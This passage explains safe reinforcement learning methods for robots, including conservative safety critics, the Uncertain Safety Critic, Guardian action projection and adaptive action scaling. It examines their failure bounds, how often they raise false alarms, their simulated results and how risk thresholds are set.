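The fast turn receives a large penalty because the policy now uses it much more often than it appears in the records. If an action never appears in the records, there is no data to keep its estimate low, so the estimate rises to the maximum of 1. The estimate for the slow turn falls slightly below its target. The critic's risk estimates are therefore cautious on average over the policy's choices (by about 0.05 in this example), but not for every action. This caution disappears as the records fill up with the current policy's behaviour.

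The method directly raises the risk estimate only for unfamiliar actions in recorded states. In unfamiliar states, the network still has to extrapolate, so a robot that gradually moves into a new part of the room may get little extra protection until it has recorded some steps there.

### What does the bound on failures assume?

While the robot explores, the program draws up to 100 actions from the policy and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. It has a threshold for this risk,

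ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − F),

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and F is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and F = 1%, the threshold is 0.0002, far smaller than the error one would expect from a neural network. If F is above χ, the threshold is negative and no action can meet it. The robot then takes the action with the lowest estimate anyway.

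Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each new policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)².

The error ζ comes from measuring the failure rate in a limited number of episodes. Δ is the critic's average overestimate, which lowers the bound. The last term accounts for the change from one policy to the next. It depends on δ, which limits how much the policy can change in one update, and on ε_C, the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions can cause in any state.

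The proof assumes that the critic overestimates risk on average and that every action the robot takes is below the threshold. The second assumption fails whenever the robot has to choose the least risky of several rejected actions. The bound can also be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C at its worst-case value of 2, the last term is about 2,800. To cancel it, the average overestimate would have to be 28, but the critic's output never exceeds 1. An overestimate of 1 would be enough only if δ were about 0.00001, which would make learning very slow. In practice ε_C may be much smaller than 2, but nobody can calculate it before the update.

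Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the conservative critic on five simulated tasks: two in which an agent or a car avoids traps, two in which an arm pushes a block without toppling it or leaving a boundary, and one in which a four-legged robot walks without falling. They permitted a 3% failure rate and ran each method four times. The conservative critic failed up to 50% less often than earlier methods and earned about as much reward or more. Some of the other methods also eventually reached almost zero failures, but took longer.

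A stricter limit led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with χ = 0, there were quite a few failures at the start, because the critic's estimates were still poor. Pessimism therefore gave the least protection when the critic had the fewest failures to learn from. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. At up to 500 steps per episode and five actions per second, this would take a real arm up to 14 hours.

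### The limit of pessimism

Adding a safety margin to every estimate prevents some violations, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose safe actions have a risk of 2% and dangerous ones 30%, the threshold is 10%, and the critic's errors again have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points:

| Margin added to each estimate | Dangerous actions allowed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 21% |
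| 5 points | 0.6% | 38% |
| 10 points | 0.1% | 58% |
| 20 points | 0.003% | 88% |

A more accurate critic allows fewer dangerous actions and also refuses fewer safe ones. If the standard deviation is 5 points instead of 10, a critic with no margin allows only 0.003% of the dangerous actions and refuses 5% of the safe ones. But this accuracy usually takes more data, and a robot that refuses 88% of safe actions collects little new data.

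If the robot has no data, a fully pessimistic critic gives every action a risk of 1, so no action passes the filter. The robot must then stop, hand over to a safe policy, or take an action that the filter rejects. Stopping is not always safe, for example when the robot is walking. SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty leads to the same situation, so it needs a safe prior policy.

A critic can also become useless without forbidding everything. Many learning programs use it to estimate how a small change in an action would change the risk. If the critic gives every possible turn a risk between 0.98 and 1, the policy gets almost no indication of which way to turn. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) criticise conservative critics for this reason in *Safe But Not Sorry*. They argue that these critics can mark nearly all actions as unsafe when the penalty on risk is large, which stalls learning.

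### Can a robot be less cautious without more violations?

Bethell and colleagues propose the *Uncertain Safety Critic*, which is most conservative where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. The method measures uncertainty, u, by how much a small change to a recorded example would change the critic's parameters. This measure is high for examples unlike the rest of the batch. The weight on the conservative part of the training objective is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. An example with u = 0.1 and a low cost gets a weight of about 0.1, and one with u = 10 and a high cost gets about 4.8, or 50 times as much.

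The program also picks the most uncertain examples and gives them artificial costs, which it interpolates from similar examples with more certain costs. This lowers the critic's uncertainty without any new observation. If the robot has recorded safe positions on both sides of a narrow hole, the program will interpolate a low cost for the hole too.

Bethell and colleagues tested the method in six simulated tasks. The table compares it with a conservative critic:

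| Simulated task | Cost limit | Conservative critic: reward / cost | Uncertain critic: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, easier | 1.0 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| Car to goal, harder | 5.0 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Car pressing buttons, easier | 5.0 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Car pressing buttons, harder | 5.0 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Arm reaching a point | 5.0 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
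| Two-legged runner | 0.1 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic had a lower average cost in five of the six tasks and a higher reward in four. Both improved most clearly in the arm task. In the car tasks, the differences in cost were small compared with the variation in the results. The average cost was still above the limit in four tasks. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations, but the reduction of nearly 40% in the easier button task is relative to a learner that ignored the constraint. The cost in that task was 8% higher than with the conservative critic.

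They also compared each critic's map of danger with the true map in the harder goal task. The error in the map's slopes was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for an ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one. These figures support the complaint about flat estimates. However, the conservative critic was somewhat better at separating the average levels of safe and unsafe areas.

A robot could also correct false alarms by collecting data near the limits of its existing data. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use a simulator to train a policy that collects such data, then freeze the policy before it runs in the real world. Designers can check the frozen policy before deployment and use the data it collects for a later round of offline training.

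Their method needs a function U that measures how wrong the simulator could be in each state. The designer chooses a moderate level of U, which is like a contour line on a map. The policy earns an extra reward with two parts, one for reaching this line and one for moving along it. Without the second part, the robot has no incentive to keep moving once it reaches the line, and may stay in one place.

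If the chosen uncertainty level is 0.5, a robot at 0.3 earns a reward for moving to higher uncertainty, and a robot at 0.7 earns one for moving to lower uncertainty. At 0.7, the reward for moving sideways still has 80% of its full strength, so the method discourages the robot from going too far but doesn't forbid it. U measures the simulator's error, not danger. The simulator may predict a fall down the stairs perfectly, so the designer has to penalise such a fall separately.

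Roknilamouki and colleagues tested the policy in a two-dimensional simulated navigation task, with five training runs. The policy circled the uncertain area and rarely entered it. When they added a goal, the policy circled for most of the episode and went to the goal near the end. A policy with a simpler reward for being near the edge stayed in one small part of the edge. But the experiment used a hand-written formula for U, so the robot did not have to estimate where its knowledge ended. Estimates from a neural network do not automatically give the upper limit that the method assumes. In more than two dimensions, there are also many ways to move along the edge, and the policy may keep repeating one of them.

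*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates exploration from safety. The learner can keep exploring widely because a guard replaces any action it proposes with the nearest permitted one. If the learner proposes a speed of 0.9 and the limit is 0.6, the robot moves at 0.6. The program saves the action the robot carried out, and considers only permitted actions when it estimates future rewards.

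The method avoids the over-caution of a learned critic by not using one. It works only if someone has already specified which actions are safe in every state, and for a robot, doing that is most of the original problem.

Cai and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of practice per game. On a scale where a human player scores 1, it averaged 3.02, compared with 2.07 for RLPD, an earlier method that also combines recorded and new data. In a separate safety test on Seaquest, violations still occurred, but the median time to the first one was 9,634 steps, against 4,156 for the next best method. The preprint has placeholder captions on two figures and gives two different scores for one competitor, so its numbers need independent confirmation.

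None of these three methods has results from a physical robot. The Uncertain Safety Critic ran on simulated robot tasks, while the Guardian tests used only video games.

*Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2026) makes risky actions smaller instead of replacing them. An arm that would otherwise avoid a fast push could push gently and learn something about pushing from the result. This could correct some false alarms. But the method depends on smaller actions being safer, which is not true of braking in front of a wall.

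### Who sets the threshold?

All methods that filter actions by estimated risk need a threshold, and the right value depends on how the critic's errors are distributed on the real robot. Finding that value by trying several and counting the violations causes the violations that the threshold is supposed to prevent.

Comparing two thresholds can require many violations. Suppose one threshold leads to a violation in 2% of episodes and another in 4%. A standard statistical test needs about 1,140 episodes with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the robot would cause about 68 violations in total. With 50 episodes each, the expected numbers of violations are one and two, far too few to show which threshold is safer.

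Srinivasan and colleagues chose their threshold during practice, and Shithil and Liu used recorded successes and failures to choose theirs. Both approaches avoid experiments on the final task, but they rely on the critic making similar errors there. Even a threshold chosen correctly on the real robot may not stay correct, because the critic keeps changing. In the obstacle example, the network's output fell from 0.5 to 0.045 although the obstacle was just as dangerous as before. A threshold of 0.05 would have prevented the collisions at first but allowed them later.

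The conservative critic's threshold adjusts automatically, but it becomes stricter only after the robot has failed. A designer could instead start with a very strict threshold and relax it in small steps. But unless sensors measure how close the robot comes to a violation, the designer has no clear evidence that the threshold is too loose until a violation occurs.
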